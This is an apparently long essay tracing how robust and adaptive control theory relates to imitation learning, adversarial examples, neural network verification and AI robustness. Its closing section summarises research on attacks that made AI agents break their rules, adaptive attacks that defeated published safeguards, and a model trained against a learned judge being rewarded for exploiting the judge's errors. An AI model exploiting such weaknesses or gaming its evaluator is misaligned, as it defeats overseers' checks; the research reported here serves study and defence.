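Autopilot designers in the early 1950s found that a single fixed gain did not suit an aircraft that flew over a wide range of speeds and altitudes, as a lecture by Hovakimyan recounts. One answer was a controller that adjusted its own gains in flight, such as the Honeywell MH-96 on the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, this is the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

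An electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control. The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. According to a NASA timeline, Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it in an inverted dive at 10:34:30. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The pitching grew as the aircraft fell into thicker air.

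The accident board attributed the heading error that began the emergency to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. NASA's history of the flight blames the break-up on the MH-96 adaptive controller, which destabilised the aircraft just after it had recovered from a spin. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the events in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, then designed a replacement with a proof of stability. Such proofs depended on theory that developed largely after the accident and that also turned out to have a gap.

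### Gains that drift

Some adaptive controllers refit a model as data arrive and then choose actions as if the model were correct, which is called certainty equivalence. Model-reference adaptive control instead adjusts the controller directly. The designer specifies a reference model of how the plant should respond to commands, and the controller changes its gains to reduce the difference between the plant's response and the model's. Stanford's *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026) proves for a simple case that this difference goes to zero, even if the controller never learns the plant's true parameters.

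In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed how much such proofs depended on the assumed plant. They took a controller designed for a first-order plant, one whose state is a single number, and applied it to a plant with fast dynamics that the design had left out. The gains could grow until the loop excited those dynamics and became unstable. This could happen when the command signal oscillated at particular frequencies, or when there was a persistent disturbance at the plant's output, of any frequency or even constant.

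A smaller example shows how a disturbance does this. Suppose the assumed plant is

dx/dt = x + u

so that an error x grows unless the controller acts. The controller applies u = −ky, where y is the measured value of x, and raises its gain whenever the reading differs from zero:

dk/dt = y²

In the model, any gain above 1 stabilises the plant. If the error x starts at 1 and the gain k at 0, the gain rises to 2.41, the error falls to zero and the adaptation stops. Stability has a short proof. For any fixed K above 1, the quantity x² + (k − K)² falls at the rate 2(K − 1)x², so neither the error nor the gain can grow without bound.

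Now suppose the real actuator responds through two successive lags of a tenth of a second each, and the sensor has a hum of amplitude 0.1, too fast for the loop to follow. With the lags, the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2. The hum gives y² an average of 0.005, so the gain rises by 0.005 per second even when x is practically zero. The controller holds the plant on target for about three quarters of an hour. Then the gain passes 16.2 and an oscillation with a period of 0.7 seconds starts to grow. Larger readings raise the gain faster, and the loop cannot recover because this rule can never lower the gain.

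Both omissions contribute to the failure. The gain would stop near 3, well inside the stable range, if there were no hum. Without the lags, it would rise forever, but this would do no harm. The error stays small almost until the end, so good tracking is not evidence that the gain is safe.

### Repairs, and what each one requires

Control theorists responded with a set of modifications to the adaptation rule. The table applies four of them to the example.

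| Repair | Change to the rule | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No adaptation while the reading is within ±0.1 | Gain stops near 3 | Needs a bound on the noise |
| Leakage | Subtract 0.001k from dk/dt | Gain settles at 5 | Ten times as much leakage leaves a lasting error of 0.07 |
| Projection | Keep k between 2 and 10 | Gain stops at 10 | Needs a range known to be safe |
| Slower adaptation | Divide dk/dt by ten | Failure after about eight hours | Delays the drift without stopping it |

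Dead zones and projection bring back something like an uncertainty set, since the designer must know in advance how large the noise is or which gains are safe. Leakage needs less knowledge, but it constantly pulls the gain away from values that the plant may need. Vernade and colleagues note that leakage and projection keep the parameters bounded but can leave errors whose size depends on unknown quantities. A method that Iasson Karafyllis and Miroslav Krstic published in 2025 adapts the dead zone itself and can make the remaining error arbitrarily small. Limiting the speed of adaptation is more useful combined with the other repairs, because it keeps the gain from changing as fast as the dynamics that the model omits.

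Many cases of drift occur because the controller has too little information to identify the true parameters, and persistent excitation provides more by varying the command. The Stanford lecture explains that many sets of parameters can track a constant command perfectly, but only the true ones can track a sufficiently varied command perfectly. A wrong parameter then soon produces an error that corrects it, provided that the adaptation rule, unlike the one above, can both raise and lower parameters. But excitation disturbs the plant, and a command that varies too fast can excite the neglected dynamics, as in the 1985 counterexample. Many adaptive controllers therefore do without it and learn only what they need for tracking.

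These repairs became ordinary teaching material in control. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), the outline of a course by a Boeing engineer, lists robustness to both parametric and non-parametric uncertainty under model-reference control.

There is much less evidence of uptake in reinforcement learning. The link was known by 1992, seven years after the counterexample, when Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning as a form of adaptive control. Yet when Vernade and colleagues describe current work on learners that adapt to changing environments, they list detecting a change, keeping useful knowledge and adapting quickly enough, but not parameter drift or unmodelled dynamics. They also point out that the standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms lack convergence guarantees and that more principled variants are not widely used. Because this evidence comes from one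 tutorial and not from a count of citations in the continual learning literature, it supports only a provisional conclusion that the field has neglected these problems. The question matters for any system that continues training while in use, including self-improving AI, whose alignment some researchers propose to regulate by feedback.

### An adaptive controller beneath a learned policy

Vernade and colleagues tested their own combination of the two methods on the Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. They first trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of actions' long-run value. The robot ran well after about 200,000 training steps. They then froze the policy, and 200,000 steps into deployment they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance collapsed because torques chosen for stiff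 joints moved the looser ones too far.

The gait itself was still suitable. They therefore had the policy choose a target angle r for each joint, and left the torque to a lower-level controller:

a = k₁r + k₂θ + k₃θ̇

Here θ is the joint's angle and θ̇ its speed. Before the change, they set k₁ = 1, k₂ = −1 and k₃ = 0. They recorded 200,000 steps with these gains and fitted a linear reference model of how each joint normally responded to its target. After the change, the adaptive controller altered only k₃, which acts like damping, to bring each joint's response back to the recorded one. The robot ran well again. With fixed gains, it did only slightly better than under the original policy.

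The experiment needed several of the classical precautions. A step size of 10⁻⁷ kept adaptation slow, since larger steps caused instability. A clamp, which is a form of projection, kept the adapted gain between −0.3 and 0.3. The robot's feet strike the ground in ways no linear model reproduces, so the difference between the robot and its reference model soon became too large to be informative. Vernade and colleagues therefore reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step and used only the one-step prediction error. They acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantees of the linear case.

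The test also favors the method, because when only friction falls, one adjustable gain can cancel the change almost exactly. A new delay in the motors would have been closer to the 1985 counterexample. The paper mentions a policy that continues to train after the change as an alternative, but does not compare the controller with one. The experiment, which the paper presents as an illustration, does show that an adaptive layer can rescue a fixed policy without retraining it.

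### Compounding error, the older account

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to an expert's recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the harm its mistakes can do. Suppose that in situations the expert would meet, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, and that a mistake can at worst spoil every remaining step. The expected number of extra spoiled steps is then at most about εH². If ε is one in 10,000 and a task has 100 steps, the bound is 1 of the 100 steps. A well-known remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the situations it reaches with the right actions, and adds these examples to the training data.

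In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that, with a suitable loss function, the length of the task need not matter in some settings. This result and the older bound suit chess moves or words in a sentence, where the learner can match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that both fail for continuous quantities such as motor torque. From n exact samples of a smooth function on an interval, a learner can get within about 1/n of the true values. But it will almost never match them exactly, so ε, the probability of a mismatch, is 1 and the older bound gives no useful guarantee.

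### A stable plant, a stable expert and an unstable imitator

Simchowitz and colleagues chose conditions that ought to make imitation easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise. The plant also forgets its errors. If two copies of it start in different states and receive different inputs, the distance between them after t steps is at most

Cρᵗ · (initial distance) + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between inputs at step k)

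with ρ below 1. This property, exponential incremental stability, holds for the plant by itself and for the plant under the expert's control. The learner has n demonstrations of H steps. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot consult the expert or experiment. Its policy must be a smooth function of the current state, plus any noise that does not depend on the state.

They constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for any algorithm that returns a policy of this type, some problem in the family makes the cost in operation at least proportional to

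1.05ᴴ · εₙ

until the cost reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. It does not matter how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so the bound also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards.

At the core of the proof are two plants that look identical in every demonstration near the target. With one choice of the construction's parameter, the next values of the two states are:

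| | Next x₁ | Next x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ | −0.75x₁ + u₂ |
| Plant B | −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ | u₂ |

With no input, errors die away on both plants. On plant A this depends on the interaction between the states, because x₁ alone would grow by half at each step. The experts for both plants include the term −0.75x₂ in u₁, which cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. In the demonstrations x₁ starts at zero and stays there, so they show how the expert responds to x₂ but not to x₁.

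An imitator that copies what it has seen applies u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.75x₂, where a is a guess. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a on plant A and by a − 0.875 on plant B. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so no choice of a puts both between −1 and 1, where errors shrink. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, lets errors grow by 19 per cent per step on either plant. Using the expert's response for the wrong plant multiplies errors by 2.375 per step. The initial error comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a nonlinear function that the learner can only approximate.

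Sending no input would be safe on both plants but would not imitate the expert. Accordingly, random inputs did better than every learned policy in simulations of the full construction. As behaviour cloning continued, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but its performance in operation worsened. Developers who relied on validation error, as most do, would have kept a worse controller.

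Simchowitz and colleagues relate this argument to the gap metric, which Zames and El-Sakkary introduced in 1981 to measure the extent to which one controller can stabilise two different plants. In this argument, a single controller can stabilise both plants, but no linear controller can do so while also agreeing with the demonstrations.

The result is a worst case, so the factor of 1.05 does not predict how fast errors grow on an ordinary robot. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations spread out enough to reveal the missing response. But if the plant may be unstable without control, the bound worsens to 2ᴴ·εₙ in problems with enough dimensions, and no algorithm or type of policy can avoid it using expert demonstrations alone. A year later, in the plenary lecture *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Ozay (2026) said that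 understanding of such limits still lagged behind the methods.

### Why several actions at once can help

Since 2023 most large robot-learning projects have used action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy gets a new observation and predicts the next sequence. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same stability condition to explain why this can work, even though control engineers would normally advise against running without feedback.

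If the learned feedback amplifies errors, using it less often gives the plant time to damp them. Suppose each new prediction can enlarge a deviation by a factor of 5, and the plant by itself shrinks deviations by 10 per cent per step. If the policy makes a new prediction only every 16 steps, the plant shrinks deviations by a factor of 5.4 over each chunk, so errors no longer build up from chunk to chunk. If the policy enlarged deviations by a factor of 50, 38 steps would be enough. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version, in which the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of constants describing the policy and the plant. Beyond that length, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task. Their proof assumes that the learned policy would stabilise the plant model implicit in its predictions, though that model need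 not be accurate.

They tested this on a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. The expert was deterministic and the learner could measure the full state, which ruled out several other explanations. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, but predicting longer sequences and using only the first action had little lasting effect. In this task, a low-level controller moves the robot's hand to commanded positions, which makes the system beneath the policy stable. Chunking was disastrous on the Half-Cheetah, which has no such controller.

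For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's commands in half of the demonstrations, while recording the commands the expert intended. They proved that the error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, if the plant and policy are smooth and the learned policy is accurate enough on the mixed data. On the Half-Cheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated rounds with the expert. The method does not need persistent excitation, because the noise moves the state most in the directions where errors grow fastest.

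Stability may not be the main reason chunking works well with human demonstrations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an old observation, succeeded at least as often as chunking. In other tests, including some on real robots, they matched chunking by varying the delay at random. They suggest that a chunked policy works like an ensemble of policies with different delays. These results do not contradict the theorem. The researchers agree that chunking reduces compounding error, and human reaction times cannot explain its gains when the expert is deterministic.

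In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether the plant absorbs errors. At many points in twelve simulated tasks, Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a typical prediction error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured the deviation over 24 steps. At most 5.5 per cent of the states in any set showed a clear decline, meaning roughly that the deviation would at least halve. Between 3 and 31 per cent showed a clear increase, and the rest fell in between. Over the first eight steps, 40 to 85 per cent showed an increase. Deviations typically grew quickly and then levelled off. They also seldom shrank when the policy chose a new action at every step.

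This weakens the assumption that errors decay steadily but does not refute it. The constant C in the stability condition allows errors to grow at first, and a plant that shrank them by 2 per cent per step would have counted as unresolved. But a plant that shrinks errors so slowly would need long chunks, so the theorem gives little support for the eight-action chunks that many of these policies use.

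### Two different receptions

Research on imitation learning took stability theory directly from control. The 2025 papers take their central definition from control and cite its origin, and Nikolai Matni, who contributed to the chunking theorem, had earlier worked on robust control with learned sensors. However, roboticists adopted chunking for other reasons two years before the proof, which then explained where chunking should fail.

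The repairs to adaptive control had been available for decades by 2026, yet using them beneath a learned policy was still new enough for Vernade and colleagues to call it original. One difference between the two kinds of failure is how soon they appear. A cloned policy that drifts off course usually fails within a single attempt at its task, while an adaptive controller's gain can take three quarters of an hour to become dangerous. Reinforcement learning normally uses short training episodes and resets the plant after each one, so such a gain could pass every test.

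## Adversarial examples and certified neural networks

A controller can pass every test and still fail in use if its designers tested it against the wrong errors. The form of an error matters as much as its size, so a stability margin means little until the designer states which perturbations are possible. Machine learning researchers likewise decide which changes to an image a classifier should withstand.

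### One loop with two margins

In the blog post *Structured Uncertainties* (17 April 2026), Recht describes a loop that tolerates an error of size 2 under one assumption and of only 0.004 under another. Suppose a loop has two channels, such as the water temperature and pressure of an espresso machine. Let T be the matrix that converts constant targets into the outputs they produce. One matrix that gives Recht's two numbers is

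T = [0.5, 250; 0, 0.5]

with a semicolon between the rows. The real outputs are (I + Δ) times the modelled ones, where I is the identity matrix and Δ is the unknown error. The loop breaks down if I + TΔ has no inverse.

| Errors considered possible | Smallest error that breaks the loop |
|---|---|
| The same gain error in both channels | 2 |
| A separate gain error in each channel | 2 |
| A leak from the second output into the first | None, however large |
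| A leak from the first output into the second | 0.004 |
| Any combination | 0.004 |

A leak of 0.4 per cent is enough because T amplifies whatever enters the second channel by a factor of 250 on its way to the first output. The leaked signal returns at full strength, since 0.004 times 250 is 1. In the two-channel example of Lehtomaki and colleagues, a leak also destabilised a loop that had passed every test of its channels one at a time.

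Doyle's *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982) introduced a general way to calculate such margins, the structured singular value, written μ. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

μ = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ that breaks the loop)

If the error can only be a common gain, μ equals the magnitude of T's largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5 here. If the error can be any matrix, μ equals T's largest singular value, which is about 250 here. This is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Every other error structure gives a value of μ between these two.

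Computing μ exactly is hard in general, but changing the units of measurement gives an upper bound. If the engineer measures the first channel in units a million times larger, the entry of 250 becomes 0.00025 and the largest singular value of T falls to almost exactly 0.5. Separate gain errors are the same in any units, so this proves that the loop tolerates such errors up to a size of nearly 2. The proof doesn't cover leaks, because they depend on the units. Finding the best units is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Computers reliably solve moderately sized semidefinite programs. Designing a controller that makes μ small is much harder, and Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method for it.

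### Which changes to an image count

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. A threat model states which changes an attacker may make, so it serves the same purpose as an uncertainty set in robust control. Most research limits either the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm).

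A simple classifier shows how much depends on this choice. It adds half of an image's 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, subtracts the other half, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. Brightening the whole image equally never changes the output, because the additions and subtractions cancel. If the total is 150, changing a single value cannot change the output either, since that moves the total by at most 1. But an attacker who can raise some values and lower others can bring the total to zero by changing each value by only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

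Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by about 0.4, far short of 150. Recht makes the same point in an interview, *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015), using 20 coin flips, each worth plus or minus one. The worst case, a total of 20, has a probability of about one in a million. Recht says that random errors are much more benign than worst-case ones, and that machine learning researchers almost always treat errors as random while control engineers plan for the worst.

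Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method labels correctly and for which it proves that no permitted change can alter the label. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI in 2023, cites DensePure, then among the best certified methods for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DensePure's certified accuracy was 77.8 per cent for one size of ℓ2 change and 54.6 per cent for a change three times as large, which people still could not see. FAR AI adds that real attackers can also rotate an image, cover part of it or choose an awkward photograph, and that protection against one type of change can conflict with protection against another.

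Researchers chose the usual threat models largely because they are easy to state and to calculate with. These models have no basis in measurement, unlike an uncertainty set for a motor, so a proof of robustness within one of them gives little assurance against an attacker who makes changes the model doesn't allow.

### From feedback loops to optimisation algorithms

The structured singular value applies to linear systems. Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) extend the same kind of analysis to nonlinear or poorly understood components. The engineer replaces such a component with a quadratic inequality that its inputs and outputs must satisfy. If the loop is stable for every signal that satisfies the inequality, it is stable with the original component. Seiler credits the idea to Vladimir Yakubovich, who published on it in 1971, and to Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer, who gave it its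 modern form in 1997.

Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, applied the method to the algorithms that train machine learning models. An optimisation algorithm is a feedback loop. It picks a point, receives the gradient (the slope of the function there) and uses it to pick the next point. The update rule is linear and known, while the gradient is the awkward component. For a function of one variable with its minimum at zero and curvature between m and L, the gradient u at the point y satisfies

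(u − my)(Ly − u) ≥ 0

This inequality and some refinements of it lead to a semidefinite program small enough for a laptop to solve in under 10 milliseconds. The solution gives a guaranteed rate of convergence.

The most surprising result was that the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum by repeating part of the previous step, can fail to converge with its standard settings. These settings are optimal for quadratic functions. When L/m is 25, for example, they cut the error by a third per step in the long run. But Lessard and colleagues could not certify them for other functions once L/m exceeded 18, and this failure led them to a function with L/m = 25 on which the method can cycle forever. One such function has curvature 1 between the points 1 and 2 and curvature 25 everywhere else. Its minimum is at zero, but from some starting points the method keeps cycling through roughly 0.65, −1.80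 and 2.12. Recht told Beyer that nobody had published a proof of convergence but "everybody assumed it worked in practice".

As with LQG, settings that were optimal for one class of models failed on a slightly wider class. The method was clearly transferred from control, since two of the three researchers were control theorists, including Packard, who co-wrote the μ tutorial, and they named the control method they were using.

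### A certificate worked by hand

Researchers next treated a neural network's own nonlinear parts as the awkward components. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) traces this work back to robust control. One of the best-known methods to come from it is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance.

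A network with one input x can compute the absolute value of x using two hidden ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the simplest estimate, which multiplies the largest singular values of the two layers (√2 each), gives 2.

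To find a better bound, compare two inputs that differ by d. Let p and q be the resulting changes in the two neurons' outputs. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so

p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0

These are the quadratic constraints, and the rest of the argument uses nothing else about the neurons. The output changes by p + q, and the aim is to show that this is never larger than d in absolute value. The proof is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

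d² − (p + q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) + (d − p + q)²

The constraints make the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the last term is a square. So (p + q)² is at most d², and the bound of 1 is exact.

The only creative step was choosing the multiplier 2 for each constraint. For a larger network, LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to find the multipliers and the smallest bound provable with them. Using one multiplier per neuron gives tighter bounds than using one per layer, but is slower.

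The method loses accuracy when it ignores a connection between neurons. If the network subtracts the second neuron's output instead of adding it, the result is x, and the true constant is still 1. But the two constraints allow p = d and q = −d, as if both neurons could respond fully at once, so the best provable bound is 2. As in the NASA example of linked coefficients, the analysis includes a combination that cannot occur, because one neuron is off whenever the other is on.

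A Lipschitz bound is useful for both classifiers and controllers. If the difference between a classifier's two highest scores has Lipschitz constant L and equals g at a given input, no change to that input smaller than g/L can reverse their order. A neural network controller's Lipschitz constant limits its gain, so by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable if that constant times the plant's gain is below 1. Fazlyab and colleagues, who worked in an electrical and systems engineering department, mention both uses.

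### The verifiers that lead

The most successful verification tools do not use semidefinite certificates. Since 2020 an annual competition has compared tools that try to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. In 2025, teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

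α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in several earlier years. It bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and passes these bounds through the network. In the absolute-value network, for inputs between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which proves that the output never exceeds 1. Adding the neurons' separate maxima would give a bound of 2. When the lines are too loose, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each again. This branching can take exponentially long, but graphics processors can handle many cases at once.

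| Place in 2026 | Tool | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branching |
| 2 | Vibecheck | A mixture, including linear bounds and branching |
| 3 | PyRAT | Abstract interpretation, from program analysis |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logical constraint solving |
| 5 | NNV | Reachable sets of outputs |
| 6 | CORA | Reachable sets of outputs |

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. None of the descriptions of the 13 tools mentions IQCs or semidefinite relaxations. Branching and cutting planes come from combinatorial optimisation. NNV and CORA are closest to control, since both can also verify a control loop whose controller is a neural network. Control theory therefore contributed an elegant family of certificates, but methods from computer science and optimisation scaled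 better.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. Parameter counts can be misleading, because some other networks with tens of millions of parameters had only two to five inputs. The benchmark for vision transformers, whose architecture resembles that of language models, used networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had limited them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. A benchmark for classifying sentences used a network of about 4,000 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, so these tools are far from being able to certify one.

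Even a correct proof can describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step and performs its calculations in an order that depends on the software. Control engineers face the same kind of gap between model and plant, though here it is usually small. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples and fixed the software that checked them, but they acknowledge that no rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

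Some ideas are now returning to control, where tools developed largely for image classifiers are used to prove that a feedback loop is stable. In one 2026 benchmark, the tools must certify a neural network controller for a simulated quadrotor flying in two dimensions by proving that a Lyapunov function, a learned measure of energy, decreases as the loop runs.

### A lecture where the fields met

In autumn 2019 Pablo Parrilo, who researches control and optimisation, gave a guest lecture in Aleksander Madry's course on deployable machine learning at MIT. Madry is known for work on adversarial training. Parrilo's slides, *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (2019), date robust statistics to the 1960s, robust control to the 1980s, robust optimisation to the 1990s, robust economics to the 2000s and robust machine learning to about 2015. He put Marx's remark below the list, that history repeats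 itself, first as tragedy and then as farce.

In a lecture, Parrilo presented Doyle's counterexample, integral quadratic constraints and semidefinite relaxations. He suggested that the relaxations are common because people know few other rigorous ways to certify a function of many variables. The "billion dollar question" in the lecture was how to establish that a deployed learning system works, whether by theorems or by extensive simulation. Parrilo noted that with 90,000 flights a day in the United States, a 99.9 per cent success rate would mean 90 crashes a day.

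The slides show that machine learning students at a leading university could learn about the main results of robust control, but not what the students did with them. Parrilo left open how to bridge the different cultures. One lesson in the slides was that optimality does not guarantee robustness and may hurt it. Machine learning researchers were debating a similar claim about accuracy.

### A conservation law and a contested trade-off

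In control, one such conflict is a theorem about the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. In work published in 1945, Hendrik Bode showed that for a stable loop response that falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

over all frequencies from zero upwards. Wherever feedback reduces disturbances, the logarithm is negative, so it must be positive somewhere else. A controller that halves disturbances over a band of 10 radians per second could pay for this by amplifying them by 19 per cent over a band of 40. If the plant is unstable, the right-hand side is no longer zero but π times the sum of its growth rates, and the total amplification has to exceed the total reduction.

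Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, compared the controller's designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In the 2003 printed version, Stein also answered the objection that a designer could spread the dirt invisibly thin over an infinite range of frequencies. Real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency Ω, the available bandwidth, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below Ω.

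Balancing a stick on one hand shows the consequence. A stick with its mass at the top falls at a growth rate p = √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the amplification is the same at every frequency up to Ω, it must be at least

e^(πp/Ω)

Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 hertz, or 12.6 radians per second. The minimum amplification is then about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. Practice changes these numbers only if it increases the bandwidth.

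The X-29 research aircraft had the same problem. Its growth rate reached 6 per second, and its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Bode's integral implied a peak amplification of at least about 1.75, which made the military's required phase margin of 45 degrees unattainable. Several teams using automated design methods learned this only late in the project, and the aircraft flew with about 35 degrees under an exemption. Stein blamed part of the delay on control theorists' growing preference for abstract mathematics, so control engineers also had to relearn results from their own field.

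Some machine learning researchers suspect that a similar law connects accuracy and adversarial robustness. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved one for a particular kind of data. In each example, one feature agrees with the correct label with probability 0.95, say, and small changes to the input cannot alter it. Many other features are each weakly related to the label but together predict it almost perfectly, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. Any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on such data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, because it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack.

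This limit holds for every training method, but it comes from the data. If the strong feature were always right, accuracy and robustness would not conflict. People label images correctly despite changes they cannot see, so accurate and robust recognition must be possible, at least for those changes.

Results from trained networks do not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, or that it need not. FAR AI points out that DensePure was 84 per cent accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures, a level ordinary networks had reached four years earlier, while the best ordinary network scored 91 per cent. It calls this gap a "robustness tax". The gap depends on the methods and data used, and better methods can reduce it. FAR AI also notes that pre-training, which generally makes image classifiers more accurate, makes them more robust as well. A control engineer who knows p and Ω can calculate the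 least possible amplification before designing anything, but nobody can yet calculate an equivalent limit for an image classifier.

### Whether capability brings robustness

According to FAR AI, safety researchers often assumed that adversarial robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. Go is a favourable test of this assumption because a Go program's whole task is to beat an opponent, and the strongest programs combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

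In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues, working with FAR AI, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by steering games into unusual positions that the program misjudged. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The same strategy beat two other Go programs, and a separate group at DeepMind exploited a replica of AlphaZero.

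KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so most of its training opponents shared its habits. Playing very well on average against them did not guarantee that it would play well against others, just as training against one adversary did not reliably protect the simulated robots. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

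Evidence on language models from 2025 also counts against the simple form of the expectation that larger models are more robust. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found, across models of many sizes, that larger ones were not consistently more robust unless developers trained them for it. That training worked better on larger models, because they learned more from each adversarial example. Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an agent's robustness had little to do with its size or capability.

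Safeguards can make a large difference without changing the underlying model. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers screening a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Such figures depend on the attacks used. Later that year Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. The defences' large margin against the perturbations their designers had imagined did not extend to an opponent who studied them.

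Capability may still help indirectly by making defensive training more efficient or helping developers find weaknesses. In 2023 FAR AI subjectively estimated a 20 per cent chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that it would never be solved. It was more worried about systems that train or check other AI systems than about outside attackers, since training a model with a learned judge directly rewards it for finding the judge's errors.

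## Optimising an imperfect reward model

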